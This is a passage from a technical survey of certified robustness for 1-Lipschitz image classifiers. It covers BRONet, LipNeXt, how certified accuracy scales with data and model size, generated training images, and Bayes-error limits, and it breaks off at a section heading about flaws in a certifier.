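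Lai and colleagues also justify the loss with a theorem that a family of networks with low capacity can't make its average margin loss arbitrarily small. They bound the capacity by L/τ times the average length of the training images, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. For CIFAR-10, this length is in the tens, while typical margins in a 1-Lipschitz network are below 1. With these values, the theorem's lower bound on the loss is far below zero and restricts nothing, so the experiments are better evidence for the loss than the theorem is.

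Lai and colleagues tested both networks with and without generated images. They used existing filtered sets of four million images for CIFAR-10 and one million for CIFAR-100, and generated two million themselves for ImageNet. BRONet in this table includes the new loss.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, real only | Certified, real only | Clean, with generated | Certified, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
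| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 81.0% | 69.8% | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 53.0% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 50.9% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 52.3% | 40.7% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, generated images add between 7.7 and 8.9 points of certified accuracy, while replacing CHORD LiResNet with BRONet adds at most 0.8. The gap between the two networks is wider at larger radii. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10 with generated images, BRONet leads by 1.4 points, 1.1 of which come from the new loss alone.

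Replacing only the convolutions in CHORD LiResNet gives similar results. With the new loss and the same generated images, seven kinds of convolution reached between 76.4% (LOT) and 78.3% (BRO) on CIFAR-10. Even the lowest is well above 70.6%, the best result without generated images. LOT may have come last because memory limits allowed only two LOT layers, compared with twelve for BRO.

On ImageNet, the generated images add 3.1 points to both networks, and BRONet scores 2.3 points higher than the other network with or without them. Hu and colleagues had earlier raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 35.0% to 38.3% by changing the network and adding two million generated images at the same time. Lai and colleagues got 35.3% with CHORD LiResNet without generated images, which suggests that nearly all of that earlier gain came from the images.

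## LipNeXt, Lipschitz networks with more than a billion parameters

BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet with generated images and 86 million weights. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, reaches 41.2% without generated images, but uses two billion weights. Certified accuracies are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 unless noted.

### Why earlier networks gained little from size

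Before LipNeXt, an SLL network, also Lipschitz, had already reached 1.1 billion weights. It certified 23.2% of Tiny-ImageNet test images, while Sandwich, another 1-Lipschitz design, certified 24.7% with 39 million weights. Size also helped little within a single design. In the 24-hour comparison by Prach and colleagues, increasing CPL networks from about 1.5 million to 100 million weights added only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10.

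Hu and colleagues blame much of this on recomputing orthogonal weights at every training step, which had also made larger LOT networks run out of memory. The number format also matters. Large networks usually train in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits and is much faster on current graphics processors than 32-bit formats. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which standard software can't store as compactly. LipNeXt trains stably in bfloat16, although rounding errors raise questions about its certificates. On eight H100 processors, one epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion weights and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

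### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

In LipNeXt, the matrix X that the program trains is itself orthogonal. An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from X, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies X by another orthogonal matrix that is close to the identity:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.
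3. Multiply S by a small negative number, which depends on the learning rate, to get A.
4. Replace X with X·exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ….

Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. So exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is the new X. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a, and the update rotates X by an angle of a radians. SOC builds a whole layer from such an exponential, whereas LipNeXt uses it only for the small change from one step to the next.

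This allows a short approximation of the exponential. If the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, the program stops at A²/2. It continues to the A³ term for norms up to 0.25 and the A⁴ term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential only above that. Hu and colleagues say the extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update.

The error from stopping early is tiny. For the shortest version,

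(I + A + A²/2)ᵀ(I + A + A²/2) = I + A⁴/4.

At a norm of 0.05, one update can therefore stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. Ten thousand such updates in the same direction would stretch it by about 0.2%. To stop errors from building up, the program projects X back onto the orthogonal matrices at the end of each epoch. It writes X as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ contains the stretch factors, and then replaces X with UVᵀ. LOT's formula gives the same matrix, but LOT has to compute it at every step.

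LipNeXt also borrows Lookahead, which every K steps moves the weights back to halfway between their current values and those of K steps earlier. Averaging the two weight matrices directly wouldn't work, since the average of a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right is the zero matrix. The program therefore adds up the last K matrices A, halves the sum, and applies the result to the older X. Training without the projection lowered the 256-million-weight network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 points, and training without Lookahead lowered it by 0.8. A change of seed could explain drops this small, but certified accuracy also fell at all the other radii and on CIFAR-100.

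Step 2 of the paper's training algorithm leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ. Implemented as printed, the algorithm would not keep X orthogonal, although the update formula in the text would.

### Why transformers could not simply be used

Most networks with billions of weights are transformers, but the attention layers in a standard transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, which in an image classifier usually describe patches of the image. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. With the tokens as the rows of a matrix X, the output is

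softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d) XW_V.

W_Q, W_K and W_V are trained matrices, d is a fixed scale, and softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The tokens therefore determine both the values being averaged and their weights.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. For example, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, s and −s, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and d all equal 1. The first token's output is the average of the three, 0. If this token increases slightly, the weights shift towards s, and the output rises 2s²/3 + 1/3 times as fast as the token. This factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

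Pixel values are bounded, so attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on images. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, and a larger bound gives a smaller certified radius. Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention that compares tokens by their squared distance instead of their dot product. It has a finite constant for all inputs if W_Q = W_K, but the ℓ2 bound grows roughly as √N log N for N tokens. For 196 tokens, one attention head of dimension 64, and trained matrices that don't lengthen any vector, their formula gives a bound of about 24 for a single layer.

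*LipsFormer* (2023) points out that forcing W_Q and W_K to be equal makes the network less accurate, and compares tokens by the angle between them instead. Brau and colleagues note that Lipschitz transformers have so far been more useful for stable training than for certification.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

An image classifier needs some way to combine information from different positions. Hu and colleagues took their cue from MetaFormer, a 2022 study in which operations without any trained weights did this about as well as small convolutions. A LipNeXt block works on a grid of positions with C channels each:

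1. Add a trained number to all channels at each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one position up, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The other three quarters of the channels stay in place.
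4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a trained constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Shifting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves length, as do the orthogonal matrices. Taking absolute values can't increase the difference between two inputs, so the block is 1-Lipschitz, and the bound is exact up to the last step. After the final block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

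Steps 2 to 4 amount to a convolution with a cross-shaped kernel across many channels, although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free. The practical difference is that the program needs neither a Fourier transform nor a method for orthogonalizing kernels. Certified networks had already used shifts. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites LipShiFT, a certifiably robust, shift-based vision transformer from a 2025 workshop.

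The choice is motivated by a theorem in the LipNeXt paper about single-channel convolutions that move one position at a time and use circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the grid. Such a convolution preserves the distance between every pair of inputs if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with this kind of kernel just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

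The theorem needs one more condition, because it is false on a 2 by 2 grid. The published proof derives two requirements: the squares of the kernel's entries must add up to 1, and the entries must add up to 1 or −1. These don't imply, as the proof assumes, that only one entry can be nonzero. The entries ½, ½, ½ and −½ meet both requirements, and the kernel with these entries preserves distances on a 2 by 2 grid.

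For a k by k kernel, the theorem holds if the grid is at least 2k − 1 positions wide and high, which is 5 by 5 for a 3 by 3 kernel. A distance-preserving kernel has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several nonzero entries, one could shift a copy so that its last nonzero entry, reading row by row, landed on the original's first. No other nonzero entries would overlap, so the two kernels would not be perpendicular. The gap in the proof does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which rely only on shifts preserving length.

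The theorem requires circular padding. With zero padding, values shifted off the grid are lost, so a shift can reduce the norm of its input. Zero padding still did slightly better on CIFAR-10 when the network had no trained position numbers (72.4% against 72.1%), perhaps because the zeros mark the edges. With position numbers, circular padding did better (73.2% against 72.6%).

The number of shifted channels matters much more. Certified accuracy fell to 53.6% with no shifts and was 67.4% when every channel shifted. The activation function made little difference. MinMax, which is equivalent to rotating each pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one of them and rotating back, reached 72.7%.

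Each block has two C by C matrices, where C is the number of channels, so 32 blocks with 5,792 channels contain 2.1 billion weights. The matrices must be orthogonal, so only about half of these weights can vary independently.

### Results on real images

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet on the three smaller datasets, with no generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
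|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
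| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At about the same size, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet on every dataset and at every radius, so some of its advantage comes from the design. Quadrupling the number of weights adds another 2 to 3 points at radius 36/255, but on CIFAR-10 the larger network does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. AOL and SLL networks still lead at 108/255, with certified accuracies of 49.0% and 47.1%, though their clean accuracy is much lower.

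For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean (36/255 run) | Certified, 36/255 | Clean (radius 1 run) | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
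| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The abstract's gain of up to 8 points is the difference between 22.4% and 14.2% at radius 1. LiResNet, with about one fortieth as many weights, is the only earlier network in the comparison at that radius. Its clean accuracy there is only 18.8%, so it may have been trained for margins too large for such a small network. In Prach's experiments with the offset in the loss, an offset that was too large lowered even the certified accuracy at radius 1. A better-tuned LiResNet might therefore have reduced the gain.

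Hu and colleagues claim that LipNeXt leads earlier work by 3 points at 36/255. It leads CHORD LiResNet, which reached 38.3% with generated images, by roughly that much. But BRONet with generated images is only half a point behind the larger LipNeXt and slightly ahead of the smaller one.

### Width, depth and the missing dataset experiment

To isolate the effect of model size, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on only real photographs from 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. The results below are for networks with 32 blocks.

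| Channels | Weights | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each time the number of weights in LipNeXt doubles, certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. This is the best evidence that size itself helps, because the design and the images stay the same.

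The evidence on depth is less clear. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% with 16 blocks to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, but was 26.8% with 128. However, the same combination of 128 blocks and 2,048 channels has a certified accuracy of 28.9% in the comparison of differently shaped networks with a billion weights. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, accuracy was still rising with depth at 128 blocks.

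In that comparison, 32 blocks did best with 30.0%, and the other shapes reached 28.6% to 29.6%. These differences are smaller than the unexplained one, so they don't establish 32 blocks as the best depth.

Hu and colleagues also announce an experiment on dataset size, but they report no results from varying the number of training images, real or generated. Their closest comparison is between the same CIFAR networks trained with and without a fixed set of generated images.

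### Runs with generated images

Past a certain size, making LipNeXt larger on CIFAR kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset, though they don't give figures for these runs. To counter the overfitting, they added the generated images they had used for CHORD LiResNet.

| Dataset | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
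|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | Yes | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

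For the network with 256 million weights, generated images add 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on CIFAR-100 at 36/255. They add 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 108/255. BRONet, with about a quarter as many weights, gained slightly more at 36/255 (7.7 and 8.9 points), so the benefit doesn't simply grow with network size.

Doubling the number of weights to 512 million adds another 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100 at radius 36/255, but less than a point at the larger radii. The 55.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is worth checking with a repeat run, because it drops by 16.0 points between 36/255 and 72/255, while the other networks in the same comparison lose between 10.6 and 12.7.

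These results show that a large enough Lipschitz network overfits CIFAR's 50,000 training images, which Lipschitz networks were thought unable even to fit. A network that large needs more images to benefit from its size.

### Size against data on ImageNet

LipNeXt's ImageNet results depend on the network's size and on more than a million real photographs, whereas its best CIFAR results depend heavily on generated images. About 6 of the 8 points gained on ImageNet at radius 1 may be due to size, and about 2 to the design. This estimate assumes that going from 400 classes to all 1,000 would lower the certified accuracy of the network with 64 million weights by the same proportion as that of the network with a billion weights, which fell from 30.0% to 21.1%. The smaller network would then certify about 16% on the full dataset.

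Generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet at 36/255, nearly as much as the 3.6 points from LipNeXt's design and more than twenty times as many weights. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet run that trains LipNeXt on generated images. LipNeXt also used the older EMMA loss, so it might improve with BRONet's loss, which added 1.3 points to CHORD LiResNet on ImageNet.

Making LipNeXt larger has not closed the gap between clean and certified accuracy. For the largest model on ImageNet, the gap is 15.8 points at radius 36/255 and 18.6 points at radius 1. On the 400 classes, the gap widened from 17.6 to 21.7 points as the network grew from 64 million to a billion parameters, because clean accuracy rose faster than certified accuracy.

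LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is only 57.0%, while BEiT reached 82.8% in the smoothing experiments, even with noise added to its inputs. Smoothing also has much higher certified accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images certified 25.4% of its ImageNet test sample at radius 1.5, more than the largest LipNeXt certifies at radius 1, though smoothing needs thousands of passes per image instead of one.

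In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still use LipNeXt as their example of a certified network trained directly on orthogonal matrices. They consider it an open question whether this approach can work for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues suggest training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images, which would test whether a network this large can also make use of far more real data.

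## How far more data could raise certified accuracy

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt benefited from its largest networks only when it also had extra images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so it is easier to measure how more images affect certified accuracy by removing photographs than by adding them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) took this approach. Certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 unless noted.

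### Five points per doubling

They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of the training images. When they divided the number of images by k, they multiplied the number of epochs by k, so that every network trained for the same number of steps. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. This must mean percentage points, because Prach and Lampert describe accuracy as growing linearly with the logarithm of the number of images n:

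certified accuracy ≈ a + 5 log₂ n,

where a is a constant. Going from 25,000 to 50,000 images therefore gains about as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000, although it takes ten times as many new images.

Brau and colleagues give the same figure in their tutorial, in a passage about generated images, but it comes from subsets of real photographs. The straight line is also only the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, the curve starts almost flat, because a network trained on very few images does little better than guessing. On MNIST, an easier collection of handwritten digits, it flattens near the top. The CIFAR-10 line can't continue for long either. A network trained on all 50,000 images had 62% certified accuracy, so at 5 points per doubling, accuracy would reach 100% at about ten million images.

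Longer training was a poor substitute for more images. With the dataset fixed, each doubling of the epochs helped less than the one before. The network's design also mattered little. After long training, networks made only of dense layers did about as well as convolutional ones, which normally do much better on photographs.

Prach and Lampert don't know why the growth is logarithmic, but they offer two intuitions. In one, they suppose that the prediction for a test image depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The nth training image then has a chance proportional to 1/n of being one of them, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like the logarithm of n.

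The other intuition is that the nearest training image gets closer only slowly as the training set grows. If images vary in d* independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of n training images shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d*). An estimate based on distances between CIFAR-10 images puts d* at about 28. Doubling the training set then brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and halving the distance takes about 270 million times as many images. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images to have neighbours at a distance of about 1. Neural networks generalize much better than such a classifier, so this isn't an estimate of how many images they need.

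### Why robust learning can need so much data

Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem in which ordinary learning is easy and robust learning is nearly impossible. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a class of +1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is that class multiplied by a small positive number δ, so its sign matches the class.

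An ordinary classifier can always be right by reading off this sign. But an attacker allowed changes of length δ can set the last coordinate to 0, so a robust classifier has to compute φ from the other coordinates. A perfect robust classifier exists, since it could round those coordinates back to ±1 and apply φ to get the class. However, φ can be any rule, so the combinations in the training set give no information about the rest. With d = 23 there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 covers at most 1.2% of them, and under attack no learning algorithm can be right more than about 50.6% of the time on average. The number of examples needed grows like 2^d, whereas in the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied it grew only like √d.

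Photographs are less arbitrary than this, but CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same property. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They trained networks on versions of the images that kept only some of these components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified test accuracy |
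|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain almost none of the variance, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images from them alone. A robust network can't use them, because a small perturbation can erase them. It has to rely on the high-variance components, and the strongest of these generalize badly. Using only the first 16 components, the 1-Lipschitz network certified 64% of the training images but 31% of the test images.

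### What a generated image is worth

Adding one million generated images to 50,000 real ones makes the training set 21 times as large, which is about 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, certified accuracy should rise by about 22 points. The table compares that prediction with the best-to-best gains that Altstidl and colleagues found, and with the gain of CHORD LiResNet, the larger network of Hu and colleagues. All the rates are calculated for one million generated images, though some of the best runs drew on five or ten million. The larger pools made almost no difference.

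| Network | Threat model | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.3 points | 0.7 |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.1 points | 0.5 |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 2.9 points | 0.7 |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 4.5 points | 1.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 8.9 points | 2.0 |

This comparison is rough because the 5 points come from different networks and two of the designs in the table use another norm. The S-shaped curve also flattens, which explains some of the shortfall, but probably not much. If certified accuracy followed a logistic curve from 10% to 100% with a steepest slope of 5 points per doubling, a network at 62% would still gain about 19 points from 4.4 doublings.

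LOT gained 4.5 points from a million generated images. At 5 points per doubling of the data, it would have needed about 44,000 more real photographs for the same gain, so each generated image was worth about 4% of a real one. The same calculation for CHORD LiResNet gives about 120,000 photographs, or 12%, so the value of a generated image depends partly on the network that trains on it.

Generated images should be somewhat less useful than as many new photographs, because the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. If hardly any of those show a ship from above, the model has little basis for generating one, whereas 50,000 new photographs would probably include several. Generated images can still help: in adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues found that they closed much of the gap between networks trained with and without additional real data.

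Real photographs can also fall short of 5 points per doubling. The 500,000 extra photographs used with the smoothing method SmoothAdv amount to about 3.5 doublings of the training set, but certified accuracy rose by only 1.3 points per doubling at radius 0.25 and 1.7 at radius 0.5. A classifier labelled these photographs, so they may help less than CIFAR-10's own. Even so, the use of generated images may not explain the whole shortfall in the table.

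Prach and Lampert also trained on generated images, using subsets of a set of one million from Wang and colleagues. They trained for 3,000 epochs on every subset, so larger subsets also got more training. Accuracy kept rising beyond 50,000 images, but for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size the gains eventually shrank. They suspect the lower quality of generated images is partly responsible. Their smoothed classifier, however, kept improving strongly with more of the same images, though its accuracy is an estimate from 1,000 noisy copies per image, without the confidence bound that a certificate requires. Smoothing uses an ordinary network as its base classifier, so the million images evidently still contained useful information that the Lipschitz networks failed to learn.

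### Does the gap between training and test close?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) proved in *Pay attention to your loss* that, for 1-Lipschitz functions, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the number of training examples grows without limit.

This is because a function with limited slope can change only a little between nearby points. On a bounded set of inputs, its values on a fine enough grid nearly determine it, so a finite list of template functions can approximate every relevant candidate. As the training set grows, each template's average loss on the training examples approaches its average over all possible examples, and because the list is finite, this happens for all the templates together. The argument fails for an unconstrained network, which can memorise any number of training examples by changing ever more steeply between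 them.

Béthune and colleagues also proved that if two classes lie at least some fixed distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz network can separate them without error. Together, the two results suggest that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not prevent high accuracy, given enough data. The researchers support this with a 1-Lipschitz network that reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it could only have memorised.

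But the convergence theorem is about the loss, and the network with the lowest loss need not have the highest certified accuracy, which counts the images whose margin exceeds a threshold. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. A related result in the same paper concerns the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed to guarantee a low test error depends on this dimension. For classifiers required to have a margin of m, the VC dimension grows like (1/m)^d, where d is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images and a margin of 36/255, this comes to more than 10^5,000, so no feasible dataset is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

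A more basic problem with generated images is that the theorem assumes the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test images, and a diffusion model's images come from a different one. With endless generated images, the training loss would converge to the loss on that model's images, but any difference between these and real photographs would remain. The theorem supports collecting more photographs, but it doesn't guarantee that generating more images will close the gap.

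An experiment in the same paper suggests a more practical limit, set by the loss. Béthune and colleagues trained a small network on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and multiplied the class scores by a factor τ before computing the loss. A large τ puts more weight on fitting every training image, and a small τ puts more on wide margins. With a small τ, training and validation accuracy were close together but both levelled off, leaving little gap for more images to close. With a larger τ, the network needed more images to close the gap. A loss tuned for 50,000 images could therefore cause a plateau by itself when the dataset grows to a million.

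### A ceiling from overlapping classes

Some images might be impossible to classify robustly no matter how much data there is. The Bayes error of a classification problem is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero whenever the same input can belong to more than one class.

Suppose each input is a single number. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 0.6 and class B from 0.4 to 1, and both are equally common. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the two are indistinguishable, so any guess there is wrong half the time. A third of all inputs fall in this range, so the Bayes error is one sixth, and the best possible accuracy is about 83%.

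A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 can't be robust at radius 0.05 for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55. It is both correct and robust only for members of A below 0.45 and members of B above 0.55, which make up 75% of the inputs. No other boundary does better. If the classes were 0.2 apart instead of overlapping, a boundary halfway between them would be accurate and robust for every input.

Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun apply this reasoning to certified training in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Requiring robustness extends each image's label to its whole neighbourhood, which blurs the classes together. They model this by spreading each class's distribution evenly over the permitted changes, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. They use the blurred distributions to compute an upper limit on any classifier's robust accuracy. On Moons,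 an artificial two-dimensional problem whose distribution is known exactly, the limit was 85.72% and a certified network reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10, their limit is 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, compared with a best published certified accuracy of 62.84% by their count. If this limit were right, certified accuracy at that radius could rise only slightly further, by at most 4.65 percentage points. The figure doesn't apply to the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 or to ℓ∞ 8/255, since the limit depends on the norm and falls as the radius grows.

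There are good reasons to doubt the 67.49% ceiling. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump on each image and adding them up. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Their separate, direct estimates of the ordinary Bayes error were only 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. Without the density estimate, the estimated ceiling would be around 95%.

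The formula behind the 67.49% can also give a positive unavoidable error when the true value is zero. Suppose class A runs from 0 to 0.45 and class B from 0.55 to 1. A boundary at 0.5 classifies every input correctly and is robust at radius 0.04, so the true unavoidable error at that radius is zero. But the formula counts the permitted change twice. It first spreads each class by 0.04, so that A reaches 0.49 and B starts at 0.51, and then requires the spread-out inputs to be robust at radius 0.04 as well. This gives an unavoidable error of about 0.6%.

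Other results suggest that the limit is too low. It is supposed to hold for every classifier, with or without a certificate, but the best adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, four times the radius to which the limit applies. If the limit is correct, the attacks must have missed adversarial examples for at least 6% of the test images.

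Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, CIFAR-10's classes overlap. Béthune and colleagues cite a study that found them well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that human annotators gave more than a third of the images no single fixed label. Disagreement among annotators makes some error unavoidable, but one label is usually still far more likely than the others, and only the probability of those other labels counts toward the Bayes error.

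The ceiling also depends on how strict the robustness requirement is. *Probabilistic robustness* tolerates a small share of harmful changes within the radius. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the lowest achievable error is then at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller radius. This weaker limit could allow higher accuracy.

### What stopped the four networks

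LOT and GloroNet levelled off below 70% certified accuracy at about one million generated images. Overlap between the classes can't explain this, because LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of the same test images at the same radius. The limits of the diffusion model can't be the main reason either, because LipNeXt's generated images also came from EDM, trained on the same 50,000 photographs. An outside classifier filtered LipNeXt's images, but this seems to have added less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

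That leaves the networks and their training as possible limits. Training length clearly played a part, since LOT was still improving at the end of its longest runs. The evidence on capacity looks contradictory at first. Altstidl and colleagues saw the same plateau at every network size, and Prach and Lampert write that capacity is not the current bottleneck, because a 1-Lipschitz network of dense layers, trained without augmentation, could certify almost all of its training images even at radius 1.

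But that network had to fit 50,000 images, and fitting a million is much harder. Prach and Lampert themselves expect larger models to help once the dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude. Altstidl and colleagues also tested model size narrowly, since they mostly made networks deeper, which had done little for LiResNet even before generated images were added. When Hu and colleagues added dense layers instead, the same generated images helped twice as much. The scaling law for adversarial training is consistent with this, since it also has the network and the dataset growing together.

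The plateau of LOT and GloroNet is therefore more likely due to their capacity and training than to a limit in the data. The question is open for the ℓ∞ networks because there is no equivalent of LipNeXt to compare SortNet with.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies compares generated images with equal numbers of real ones from the same source. CIFAR-10 is large enough for a small version of this comparison. One would train a diffusion model on 5,000 of its photographs, then train classifiers on those 5,000 plus up to 45,000 more images, either generated or real. At 5 points per doubling, adding all 45,000 real images should raise accuracy by about 17 points, and the difference between that gain and the gain from generated images would directly measure how much less the generated ones help. Repeating the test with a diffusion model trained on all 50,000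 photographs would show how much of that difference comes from training the diffusion model on too few photographs.

A larger version could use ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, which has over a million real photographs and so reaches the sizes at which LOT and GloroNet levelled off. In both versions, network size, training steps and the number of images would have to vary independently, with the same augmentation for both kinds of image and a loss retuned for each dataset size. The possible causes predict different results:

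| Main limit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Accuracy keeps rising with real images after it stops rising with generated ones |
| Network size | Accuracy levels off at similar numbers of real and generated images, and later in larger networks |
| Training length | Accuracy rises with more steps even when the images stay the same |
| Overlapping classes | Accuracy approaches the same level for all large networks, even with more real images |

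The small version would take 216 runs, one for each combination of three network sizes, three training lengths, four dataset sizes, two kinds of image and three random seeds. At one to two days per run, as in the study by Altstidl and colleagues, that is roughly 5,000 to 10,000 processor-hours, or one to two times the processor time used in their whole study.

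## Where the guarantees fail or do not apply

More data and larger networks can raise certified accuracy, but the figure is meaningful only if the certifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust. The proofs behind the certificates cover mathematical formulas, not the programs that compute the certificates, and those programs can have bugs.

### Three flaws in one certifier

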